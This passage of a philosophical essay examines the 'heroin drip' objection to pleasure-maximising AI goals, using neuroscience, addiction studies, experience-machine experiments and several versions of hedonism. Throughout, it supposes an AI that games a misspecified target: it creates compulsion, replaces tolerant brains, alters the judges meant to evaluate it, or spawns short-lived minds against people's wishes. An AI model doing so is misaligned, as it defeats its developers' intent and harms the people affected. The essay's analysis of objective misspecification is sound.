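Wanting and liking normally occur together, which is why people confuse them. The two systems overlap so closely that a single neuron can carry signals about both. An electrode stimulates whatever cells surround its tip, so it may well produce some of each. But the lever experiments measured only how often a rat pressed, which is a measure of wanting. Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". In hindsight, they had shown only that current at certain sites makes an animal seek more current.

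Some early results make more sense on this reading. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate. At another site, Olds found that stimulation increased eating by almost half, and the same rat pressed for it more than 1,000 times an hour. If the current felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, the rats should have eaten less. The current seems more likely to have made them want things, including food and the next press. This evidence isn't decisive, because the first bite of a good meal is pleasant and also makes people want the second.

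Frantic self-stimulation therefore doesn't prove great pleasure. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI meant to produce pleasure if they measure pleasure by how eagerly people return to its source. The AI could then score very well by making everyone behave like Portenoy's patient, and the developers would get compulsion instead of the happiness they wanted. A target that favours self-strengthening processes could produce the compulsion with no pleasure at all.

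### What happens to the pleasure of heroin

Heroin can be intensely pleasant at first, but the pleasure fades with repeated use. The nervous system adapts to the drug, so the same dose has less effect, which is called *tolerance*. Users can take more to make up for it, but heroin also slows breathing, and large doses can be fatal.

The adaptation also causes *withdrawal*. When the drug wears off, the adapted brain is out of balance, and the user sweats, aches, vomits, sleeps badly and feels wretched. Another dose brings relief, which is pleasant in its way. But someone who began using heroin to feel much better than normal may end up using it mainly to feel normal, with spells of misery between doses.

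Meanwhile, desire for the drug can remain strong or grow. In the experiment behind *Gene expression changes following extinction testing in a heroin behavioral incubation model*, rats gave themselves heroin every day for two weeks. One group increased its intake from about 7 infusions a day to 12, which is consistent with growing tolerance but doesn't prove it. After one day without heroin, rats made about 81 responses trying to get it, while rats that had gone 14 days without it made about 303. *Opioid and Sucrose Craving Are Accompanied by Unique Behavioral and Affective Profiles* also found that craving for heroin rose over 30 days without it, as did craving for sugar pellets, so the pattern isn't unique to opioids.

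The earlier resource example shows how much tolerance might matter to an AI. If its invented figures measure pleasure per year, an ordinary life yields 50 and a brain on heroin yields 90 for a fifth of the resources. If tolerance halves heroin's pleasure every year, which is also an invented rate, the yield falls from 90 to 45, then 22.5, and so on. If the AI has to serve the same hundred people throughout, heroin gives them more pleasure than ordinary life over three years, with an average of 52.5 a year, but less over four, with an average of about 42.

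If the AI can use the resources it frees up to keep more brains, each one needs to average only 10, and heroin stays ahead of ordinary life for nearly eighteen years. Including withdrawal would shorten both periods. But because an experience-based target counts pleasure no matter who has it, the AI could also replace each brain with a fresh one when it became tolerant. If replacement took few enough resources, even heroin might produce more total pleasure than ordinary life, though most people would find this more horrible than the original drip.

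### Rats with a choice between drugs and company

Most addiction experiments offer animals a drug and no alternative. Animals that have other options often turn the drug down. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues in which 94 per cent of rats chose sweetened water over intravenous cocaine.

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) let rats press one lever for a drug or another to open a door and spend time with another rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats chose the other rat more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine and showing behaviour that resembled human addiction. The preference weakened when the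 researchers delayed access to the other rat or punished the rats for choosing it.

Rats that gave up methamphetamine for company were also less prone to later craving. When the researchers took the drug away instead, male rats pressed for it about 15 times in a half-hour test on the first day and about 32 times on day 45. Males that had chosen company went from about 20 presses to 25, and NIDA reports no sign of the usual growth in craving. Venniro cautioned that human social life is far more complicated than a rat's.

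Later work with cocaine gave the same result. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper on addiction treatment, describes a 2021 experiment by Venniro and colleagues in which every rat always chose company over cocaine, unless the company was delayed or came with a punishment.

Alcohol is an exception. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, found that 28 of 32 male rats preferred alcohol to a cagemate. In a second experiment, even rats that had lived alone for weeks chose alcohol about 96 per cent of the time. Rats kept choosing it when it required 10 to 16 times as many presses as company did. The visits in the first experiment were short, lasting 45 seconds at most, but reducing them to 15 seconds made no difference to how hard the rats worked for them.

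Company can also reduce drug seeking when rats aren't choosing between it and the drug. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, trained male rats to take cocaine or heroin, then kept them off it for several weeks. Rats that spent 30 minutes with two young rats before a test made fewer attempts to get the drug than rats that spent the time alone. Toy rats and anaesthetised rats had no such effect. Recordings from 380 dopamine neurons in six rats found that 22 per cent responded only to cocaine seeking, 17 per cent only to company and 9 per cent to both. The desire for a drug and the desire for company therefore seem to depend on largely separate groups of neurons, even within one small region of the brain.

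These results undermine the idea that animals will always choose whatever acts directly on the reward system over the alternatives. They don't show that company is more pleasant than heroin, because a choice between levers still measures wanting rather than pleasure. Choosing to open the door to a companion is no better proof of pleasure than frantic lever pressing is.

### An actual drip and an ideal drip

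The evidence affects two versions of the objection very differently. In one, the AI uses real heroin. In the other, it uses an *ideal drip*, a hypothetical device that keeps a mind in intense pleasure for as long as it runs, without tolerance, withdrawal or illness.

Actual heroin is a poor way to maximise pleasure. Its pleasure fades, withdrawal adds misery, and users' persistence is better evidence that they want the drug than that they like it. An AI that understood this and had to look after the same people for life would probably not give them heroin. Present-day electrodes are harder to judge. Olds's rats kept pressing the lever at the same rate for months, so the effect of the current didn't wear off as the pleasure of heroin does. But nobody knows how much the rats enjoyed it, and Portenoy's patient was in a terrible state.

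An ideal drip avoids these problems by definition. That reply would be weak if there were good reason to think such a device impossible, but the experiments give little reason to think so, because they tested existing drugs and electrodes on brains that evolved to adapt to repeated exposure. An AI able to redesign brains could try to remove that adaptation. Research on wanting and liking might even help, because if the two are separable, the AI could target liking directly and add only as much wanting as it needed. A commenter on the LessWrong essay similarly argued that a proper pleasure machine would stimulate liking and wanting together, and perhaps learning too.

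The ideal drip might still be impossible. Pleasure might depend on contrast, in which case a mind in constant bliss would stop noticing it. Another commenter argued that a machine without variety could never deliver maximal pleasure. If variety matters, the AI could supply it too, or engineer permanently high moods in people who otherwise live as they do now. Premise 3 is therefore a prediction about engineering, and it looks weak for an AI limited to existing drugs and implants but much stronger for one that can build new kinds of minds.

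The distinction also affects premise 4, the claim that the outcome is bad. Much of the horror of a heroin drip comes from craving, sickness and early death, which a hedonist can also condemn. An ideal drip would cause none of these, so anyone who still thinks the outcome is bad needs a different reason.

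## Whether a life of stimulated pleasure is bad

Philosophers have mostly used two imaginary devices from the 1970s to ask whether a life that feels wonderful throughout could still be bad. The devices offer very different lives.

### Smart's electrodes and Nozick's machine

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1973) imagines a bald "voluptuary of the future" with electrodes in his skull, an idea borrowed from Olds and Milner's rats. Separate electrodes produce the pleasures of sex, eating, drinking and so on. To remove the practical objections, Smart supposes that the man does his full share of work, comes home to a few hours at the switch, and suffers no aftereffects. Medicine, farming and engineering might eventually become so good that most people could spend most of their time this way without hunger or disease. Smart thinks a pure hedonist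 would have to call this a satisfactory society. His own first reaction is "Surely not", though he admits that humans evolved and weren't made for higher things, or for anything else.

Smart has no doubt that the electrode operator is contented and enjoys himself. He finds it harder to say whether the man is happy, because he thinks that calling someone happy partly expresses approval of being in that state. A person might know that he would be perfectly contented as an operator from tomorrow onwards and still be annoyed today to learn that he was going to become one. Smart once experienced the reverse when he bought a ticket for a cable car up a steep mountain. He knew he would soon regret it, but he would have been annoyed if he had been refused the ticket. So the reluctance beforehand and the contentment afterwards can both be genuine, and neither involves a mistake about the facts. Smart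 concludes that two utilitarians who disagree about the operator simply have different ultimate attitudes.

The other, much more famous device, from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), gives people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe that everything is really happening. Every two years they come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Anyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In a second version, from 1989, people choose for the rest of their lives.

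Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and suggests some reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can construct. He then imagines a machine that turns people into whoever they would like to be, and another that produces any result in the world they would have produced themselves. He thinks something would still be missing, perhaps living one's own life in contact with reality.

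Nozick's experience machine gives a person the experience of a full life, with struggles, friends and achievements, but that life is false. Smart's operator gets only pleasure from his electrodes, and he knows he is sitting at a switch. Deception is therefore a reason to refuse the machine but not the electrodes. One reason to refuse the electrodes is that the operator's life is empty, but a person in the machine would never feel that emptiness.

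The drip outcome is closer to Smart's example, although his operator still has a job. An AI with an experience-based target could build either device, depending on which produced more pleasure from the same resources. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses a variant without a simulated life to argue against giving an AI this target. In it, scientists offer to give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can interfere. According to the essay, most people decline, though it gives no figures.

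### What people choose in experiments

For decades, many philosophers thought Nozick's machine decisively refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes how experiments weakened that confidence. The main suspicion was that people's answers reflected *status quo bias*, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. Someone might turn down the machine because they dislike upheaval rather than because they value reality.

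One way to tell these apart is to reverse the choice. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now unplug. Some read that they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and others as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. This version has its own bias, because a preference for the status quo now favors staying in the machine.

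*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) tried to balance the choice between the machine and reality by asking participants to advise a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in each without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that both of Boris's possible futures would be equally happy. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested whether people refuse the machine because they would lose their friends and family.

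| Study | Choice | People asked | Share for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Best life for Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Best life for Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |
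| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a machine permanently | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, when friends and family are entering their own machines | 101 | 68% |

People's answers depend on how researchers describe the choice, but status quo bias explains only part of the variation. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, had called this bias the best explanation for people's refusal to use the experience machine. But in his 2014 experiments, support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for Boris's story than for Nozick's. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and only 12 to neutralising the status quo.

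De Brigard's results also reflect more than a preference for the status quo. The machine was the status quo in both versions, yet far more people wanted to stay when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. With 24 students in each group the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed test, but that figure matches the prison version, and half the students offered Monaco were willing to leave.

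The results about friends and family are hard for a hedonist to explain. In both versions the machine supplies enhanced copies of everyone the participant loves, so the experience inside is the same. The versions differ in whether the real people are still outside. If that matters to someone, either they care about more than their own experience or they feel a duty to stay, despite the instructions to ignore the effects on others. Weijers also found that people with more interest in virtual reality and people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

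Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so they keep their jobs, their families and mostly true beliefs. People may therefore mind artificial pleasure less than they mind losing contact with the real world. The drip outcome involves both, so the pill result doesn't show that people would accept it.

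When the two lives were equally pleasant, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose the real one. Of the eight who didn't, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a severe flaw. Rowland answers that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. A more serious problem is that participants gave up no pleasure by choosing the real life, so even someone 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is false. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

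*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis 2021) reports an experiment on a scenario very close to the heroin drip, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent of participants, at a university in China, called this a good future that people should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting, and that asking about everyone at once may provoke moral judgements instead of judgements about well-being. Imagining the machine as boring would be a mistake, because it gives constant pleasure by definition. But moral judgements are relevant to an AI's goal, since developers who choose pleasure as the goal are choosing a future for everyone.

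The experiments make it hard to use Nozick's machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. Even if he is right, we can infer little from that about bare pleasure, which almost nobody in Inglis's experiment found attractive.

### How much the missing goods have to matter

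Showing that pleasure isn't the only good would not establish premise 4. Rowland describes a view on which reality has value in itself, but a life of great pleasure in the machine is still better than a much less pleasant real one. He thinks many people hold this view, and it fits De Brigard's prison and Monaco results. Someone who holds it rejects hedonism but may still prefer the drip outcome. In the earlier resource example, the electrodes produced ten times as much pleasure as ordinary lives, so friendship, knowledge and reality would have to add a great deal of value to make the ordinary lives better.

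In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one can make a future almost worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition, which finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that cares about all the feelings people enjoy but not about whether those feelings correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made great discoveries and found the perfect lover without doing either. The drip outcome has both faults, because it repeats one pleasure and that pleasure doesn't correspond to anything.

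An example with invented numbers shows what this adds. Suppose an ordinary life rates 5 for pleasure, 5 for friendship and 5 for discovery, and a life on the drip rates 10, 0 and 0. If the value of a life is the sum of its ratings, the ordinary life is worth 15 and the drip 10, but the drip still produces more total value if it needs few enough resources per person, as it did when the developers added other goals to pleasure. If the value is the product, the ordinary life is worth 125 and the drip is worth 0, however many people are on it.

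Multiplication is too severe, though, because it gives no value to the comfortable afternoon that morphine gives a dying patient who is alone and can no longer discover anything. She still has something good that afternoon. A more believable view is that pleasure has some value on its own, but less than it has as part of a fuller life. This view creates a problem for premise 4, because quantity then matters again. If a life on the drip is worth a hundredth of an ordinary life, an AI that can support a thousand drip lives with the same resources as one ordinary life will still choose the drip.

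Nozick is cautious about very large quantities of happiness. He says most people would accept a little less happiness for a life that gets better instead of worse, but they might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more of it. A critic who rejects hedonium on any scale has to hold that bare pleasure can add only a limited amount to the value of the world, however much of it there is. Many people find this plausible, since two galaxies of identical bliss do not seem twice as good as one. But it is a substantial claim about value, and a hedonist will want a reason to accept it.

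### The hedonist who accepts the outcome

A hedonist can agree that the drip outcome horrifies people but deny that their horror is good evidence that such a life is bad. Many people who refuse such devices are judging something other than the device described. Among those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's experiment, 34 per cent ignored some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help. Löhr tested whether philosophers resist such errors better than other people in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who did.

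Pleasure this intense is also hard to imagine. Nobody has felt years of undiminished bliss, so people probably picture what they have seen, such as an addict slumped in a doorway. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* suspected that even the word "machine" makes people think of a morphine pump. Another commenter expected the streets to be deserted if an experience machine were easy to get. That may be right, but it would show only that people want the machine, and people can want things that are bad for them.

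Even a reaction that survives careful imagination may come from habit. Smart imagines a universe containing a single being, who wrongly believes that others are being horribly tortured and is delighted. He thinks this universe is better than one in which the same being grieves over the imagined torture, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody to harm. He compares our disgust to that of someone who got an electric shock in childhood whenever they tasted cheese. Because sadists in our world do harm, we dislike sadism even when it can't harm anyone. Smart doesn't apply this argument to his electrode operator, but a hedonist easily could. The drugged stupors people know about involve illness and neglected children, and people may still feel disgust at an imagined stupor that involves neither.

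Another explanation is evolutionary. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain evolutionary debunking arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped some value and that selection doesn't track which values are correct.

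People would probably have evolved to find life on a heroin drip repellent whether or not it was bad, because ancestors who were content to lie still in bliss would have left few descendants. Smart explains the taste for complicated pleasures in a similar way. He says that humans survived by thinking and striving, so it is not surprising that they like intelligence and complexity.

The argument seems to apply to pleasure too. Animals that enjoyed food and sex and hated injury left more descendants, and a creature that considered its own pleasure worth pursuing would have had the same advantage. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that a passive life is bad, it should also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they extend to other beliefs in this way. They also cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and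 Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Impartial concern would help a utilitarian, but it leaves open whether we should want pleasure or something else for everyone.

A hedonist can reply that pleasure is different from other supposed goods because people know it directly. Someone with a toothache doesn't infer from a theory that it is bad, and evolution can explain why teeth hurt without casting doubt on how the pain feels. This gives good support to the claim that pleasure is good, but hedonism also says that nothing else is, and experiencing pleasure can't show that. Debunking can weaken the case for other goods without showing that they have no value. Similarly, someone who learns that a pill made them believe there are baobabs in Australia has not learned that there are none. A reasonable person could become more sympathetic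 to hedonism because of this argument, but it would be hard to become certain of it.

### Accepting hedonism but rejecting it as an AI's target

Some hedonists avoid the conclusion that a heroin drip would be best by changing what counts as the most pleasure. Others accept that conclusion but still refuse to have an AI put people on the drip.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hedonistic utilitarian who is offered Nozick's experience machine should probably stay outside, because he would do more good by persuading two other people to enter than by entering himself. An AI that can connect everyone removes this reason, so a hedonist who refuses to give an AI the goal of producing pleasant experience needs another reason for refusing.

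One safeguard against building the drip is uncertainty about hedonism. How much it protects depends on how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is true. Dale and Saad discuss a view called My Favourite Theory, on which people should follow whichever theory they find most credible. On this view, a developer who is 51 per cent confident in hedonism should build the drip and give no weight to the theories that make up the other 49 per cent.

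Another approach is to weight the value of each outcome under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. In the resource example, the electrodes are worth 50,000 under hedonism and ordinary lives are worth 5,000. Suppose that under a rival theory the electrodes are worth nothing and ordinary lives are worth 5,000, again with invented figures. A developer with only 10 per cent confidence in hedonism would be indifferent between them, because a tenth of 50,000 is 5,000. With any more confidence, the developer should choose the electrodes. If the electrodes are instead a catastrophe worth minus 50,000 under the rival theory, the developer needs to be more than 55 per cent confident in hedonism to choose them. Uncertainty therefore protects against the drip only if the drip is a disaster under the rival theories, and not merely a waste. The calculation also works only if value is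 measured in the same units under both theories, and Dale and Saad count such comparisons among the problems for this approach.

They prefer a moral parliament, in which each theory has influence in proportion to its credibility and the outcome is a compromise. Hedonists might get some hedonium in a distant part of the galaxy in return for leaving everyone else alone. Many hedonists would be quite happy with that, but this compromise is a very different goal from maximising pleasant experience.

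Even without a compromise, a hedonist has a reason to wait, because putting everyone on the drip is irreversible. Nobody would be left to discover that hedonism was false, or that the programmers had missed an even better kind of pleasure. An AI whose target is pleasure might look for better pleasures, but it has no reason to ask whether pleasure was the right target. Waiting would also sacrifice very little pleasure. If the drip could run for a billion years, a century spent checking the argument would take up one ten-millionth of that time. But this only justifies a delay. A hedonist who was still convinced after a century would have to start building the drip unless they found new reasons for doubt.

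The wishes of the people affected are a more lasting obstacle, though hedonism alone gives them surprisingly little weight. Smart points out that people could dread becoming electrode operators and be perfectly contented afterwards. A hedonist counts the dread as displeasure, but it is brief, and the bliss that follows easily outweighs it. To give people's refusal more weight, the hedonist needs another reason. One possible reason is doubt about hedonism, since nearly everyone's refusal is at least some evidence that the theory has left something out. Another is that people who learned that a project meant to put them on a drip would try to stop it, and the conflict could leave the world with much less pleasure than cooperation would.

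Dale and Saad argue that an AI able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's preferences, even if a personal assistant reasonably could. Even hedonists who think the truth of hedonism isn't a preference have good reason to oppose a rule that lets confident people impose their theory through an AI, because other developers will be equally confident in other theories and the rule would let them impose those too.

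A hedonist who accepts these reasons agrees with step 5, that developers should not give an AI this target, but rejects premise 4. The argument still works with a weaker premise in its place: there is a serious chance that the outcome is far worse than the alternatives, nobody could undo it, and nearly everyone it would happen to is against it. A person can accept this premise and still think that the drip outcome would be the best possible world. Defenders of hedonium reject step 5 as well, because they are confident enough in their theory to want hedonium as the target.

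The concession also depends on circumstances. If the case for hedonism became overwhelming and everyone freely asked to go on the drip, a hedonist would no longer have any of these reasons to object. Anyone who still objected would have to think, as Yudkowsky does, that the outcome was bad in itself.

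## Versions of hedonism on which stimulation is not the best outcome

Some hedonists reject premise 3, which treats pleasure as a single quantity. On that premise, an hour of electrode stimulation can be worth as much as any other hour, even after a thousand identical ones. If pleasures differ in kind, or if repeated ones stop adding value, direct stimulation might not be the best outcome even if only pleasure has value. But an AI given one of these views as its target would look for the easiest way to satisfy the new definition, and the result might be no better than a heroin drip.

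### Mill's competent judges

Critics of the nineteenth-century utilitarian John Stuart Mill complained that hedonism was a philosophy fit for pigs. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters.

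Only that stronger result would rule out the drip. In the resource example, stimulated brains needed so few resources that if the pleasures of friendship were only somewhat better than the electrode's, the AI could make up the difference with a larger number of stimulated brains. If no amount of stimulation can compensate for losing the pleasures of friendship, it no longer matters how few resources stimulation needs.

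Mill thought people often turn to lower pleasures because they have lost the capacity to enjoy higher ones, and he doubted that anyone who could still enjoy both had ever calmly preferred the lower. By that standard, a heroin addict in withdrawal is a poor judge of whether the drip is better, despite having lived with and without heroin and repeatedly choosing it. The addict may also want the next dose more than they like it. Portenoy's patient had lived both with and without stimulation too, but she kept changing her mind about the stimulator. Someone who has recovered from addiction and enjoys novels again would be a better judge, though they might stay off heroin because they fear illness rather than because they rate the pleasure low.

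The test would be rigged if choosing the drip counted as proof that a person had lost the capacity for higher pleasures, because no one's preference for the drip could then count in its favor. Someone would have to check that capacity separately, for example by seeing whether the person still enjoys a friend's company when the drip is off.

Nobody has tried an ideal drip, so there are no judges of it. An AI could create some by giving volunteers a year on the drip and a year of ordinary life, with their faculties intact throughout. If nearly all of them then chose the drip, Mill would have to rank it higher. But the AI might alter the volunteers to get that verdict, so developers would have to require judges it had not altered.

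If the judges favoured the higher pleasures, they would still be comparing experiences, so the delight of finishing a great novel would count even if the novel did not exist. The AI could give a mind false memories of reading one and then replay the pleasure of the last page forever. Smart's electrode operator does badly on this view, but a person in Nozick's experience machine could do very well.

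### Crisp's lemonade and the altered oyster

Mill's view faces a well-known dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, they seem to differ from lower pleasures only in quantity. If they are better because they are nobler, then nobility matters as well as pleasure. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp tries to resolve this dilemma in a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003).

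He starts from his own example of a soul choosing between two lives on Earth. It can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77 after a successful and cheerful life, or an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath but which can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1 (both figures are invented), the oyster's total passes Haydn's after 7,700 years, and the total for a mind on the drip would pass it much sooner.

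Crisp replies with the example of a woman who has enjoyed both an ice-cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*. She says that however long the lemonade lasted, she would never enjoy it as much as she enjoyed the novel's wit, syntax and characters. She also judges lemonade by its qualities, such as coolness and sweetness, so judging a novel this way is nothing special. The novel's qualities explain why she enjoys it, but on Crisp's account only the enjoyment benefits her. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, because a hedonist can explain why people enjoy one thing more than another without treating the qualities that explain it as separate goods.

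It gives much less protection against an AI. In Crisp's next example, the angel in charge of allocating lives offers to change the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp thinks the hedonist must accept that the oyster life would then be better for that soul. An AI able to redesign minds could change desires in the same way. The lemonade drinker's preference is a reason not to put her on the drip as she is now, but not a reason against changing her or creating someone else who loves lemonade more than anything.

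What the AI would do to these minds depends on what enjoyment is. In the draft, Crisp defends *preference hedonism*, on which a pleasure is an experience that the person desires while having it, because of how it feels. The stronger the desire, the greater the enjoyment. An AI with this target would choose an experience that is easy to produce and increase the desire for it. Craving the next dose wouldn't count, since the desire has to be for the current experience. But a mind that intensely desired the feeling of lukewarm water while having it would count as enjoying itself greatly. In the published version, Crisp (2006) instead defends the traditional view that enjoyment has a "feeling tone" of its own. An AI with that target would increase the feeling tone directly.

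These two accounts can disagree about the same experience. In the comments on the EA Forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a meditator describes learning to enter jhanas, which are states of intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure becomes boring, though no less intense, and the meditator feels like doing something less pleasant. The meditator is giving up a great deal of enjoyment if enjoyment is a feeling tone, but has already lost most of it if enjoyment depends on desire. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that an AI would need to know which account was right before deciding whether to cure boredom or ignore it.

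### Feldman and pleasure in true things

The philosopher Fred Feldman goes further in separating pleasure from sensation. On his *attitudinal hedonism*, pleasure is the attitude of being pleased about something, as when a father is pleased that his daughter passed her exams. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, quotes one of Feldman's arguments for this view, which compares sunbathing with drinking a cold beer on a hot day. Sunbathing feels warm, dry and drowsy, while the beer feels cool, wet and invigorating. Feldman concludes that the person's attitude must make both of them pleasures, because the two experiences feel nothing alike.

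An AI with this target would create minds that were as pleased as possible about whatever took the fewest resources to think about, and those minds might not feel much. Ben Bramble, who thinks hedonists should define pleasure by how it feels, objects that if pleasure is an attitude, a life can become better without feeling any different to the person living it. An AI could then raise its score by editing attitudes alone.

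Truth-adjusted hedonism gives more value to pleasure in things that are true than to pleasure in things that are false. A woman in Nozick's experience machine is pleased to have written a great novel, but she hasn't written one. If, for illustration, pleasure in falsehoods counts for a tenth as much as other pleasure, hers is worth 10 instead of 100. An AI with this goal therefore has a strong reason to leave people in the real world.

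But it has no similar reason to avoid the heroin drip. Smart's operator knows he is sitting at a switch, and if that delights him, his delight is about something true. An AI could use an electrode to make a mind ecstatic that two and two make four. Truth-adjustment restricts only what a pleasure is about, so the value of that ecstasy would stay at 100. Truth-adjustment therefore excludes the experience machine but allows the electrodes, and Mill's test may do the opposite.

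Developers could combine the two and count only higher pleasures taken in true things. The AI might then have to provide real novels and real friends. That would be a big improvement, but two people whose lives felt exactly the same could have very different scores, so the target would no longer depend only on how pleasant experience feels.

Bramble argues against any view of this kind. If something could benefit people without affecting their experience, he says, it could also benefit them after death, but Vincent van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate. He concludes that nothing benefits people unless it changes how their lives feel. He admits that posthumous fame might help a little, but sees no principled reason why it could help only a little. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks the fame did make van Gogh's life go better, and it does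 not apply to developers who care about truth for reasons other than people's well-being.

### Bramble on repeated pleasures

Bramble's own version of hedonism more directly challenges the idea that the drip is the best outcome. He discusses Feldman's fictional character Porky, who lives in a pigsty and gets all his pleasure from obscene activities with the pigs. Porky is never injured, lonely or bored. His life seems poor however long it lasts, and it resembles the drip outcome about as closely as a life without advanced technology can. Some hedonists insist that Porky is well off, but Bramble thinks hedonists don't have to accept this.

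One of Bramble's reasons is that the pleasures people notice most easily may not be the most pleasurable. Bodily pleasures usually come on suddenly, in a particular part of the body, and hold a person's attention. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly, affect the whole of a person's experience, and require attention to something else, so they may be much greater than they seem. Bramble borrows an example in which someone notices a refrigerator's whine only when it stops, and then realises how unpleasant it had been.

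The example makes it plausible that people overlook some of their feelings, but it doesn't show that the feelings they overlook in love are more pleasurable than heroin. If people are bad at observing their own pleasure, their impression that love is better is also unreliable. An AI that could measure these overlooked pleasures might also learn to produce them by direct stimulation.

Bramble's other reason is that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a life goes. Porky's pleasures soon repeat, but each friendship differs from the last, and learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle. If an electrode gives a mind 100 units of pleasure in the first hour and an identical 100 in every later hour, on this view a thousand hours are no better for that mind than one. An AI that aimed at well-being in this sense would have no reason to keep anybody on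 an unchanging drip.

A person's thousandth cup of morning coffee still seems to do them some good, which is an obvious objection to Bramble's view. Bramble answers that many repeated pleasures contain something slightly new, such as a different café or conversation. Even an identical cup can be useful because it refreshes people and keeps them going until the next new pleasure. This answer explains many cases, but it is hard to believe that exact repetition makes no difference when the experience is painful. The thousandth identical hour of torture surely makes a life worse. A hedonist who agrees needs to explain why repetition cancels the value of pleasure but not the badness of pain.

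Hedonists might also object that Bramble values something besides pleasure, because he does not value each pleasure in proportion to how pleasant it is. He replies that variety matters only when people feel it. His definition of hedonism requires that two beings who felt exactly the same pleasures and pains throughout their lives be equally well off, and his view meets this requirement.

An AI could still get around Bramble's rule about repetition by replacing the minds. The rule concerns what is new within one person's life, and an hour of bliss is new to a mind that has just begun to exist. A thousand minds that each last an hour would get 100,000 units of value in total, compared with 100 for one mind kept on the same drip for a thousand hours. An AI aiming for total well-being would therefore produce a stream of very short lives. To prevent this, developers would also have to say that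 repetition across different lives adds nothing, but then a second person's first experience of happiness might count for nothing because someone else had already felt it.

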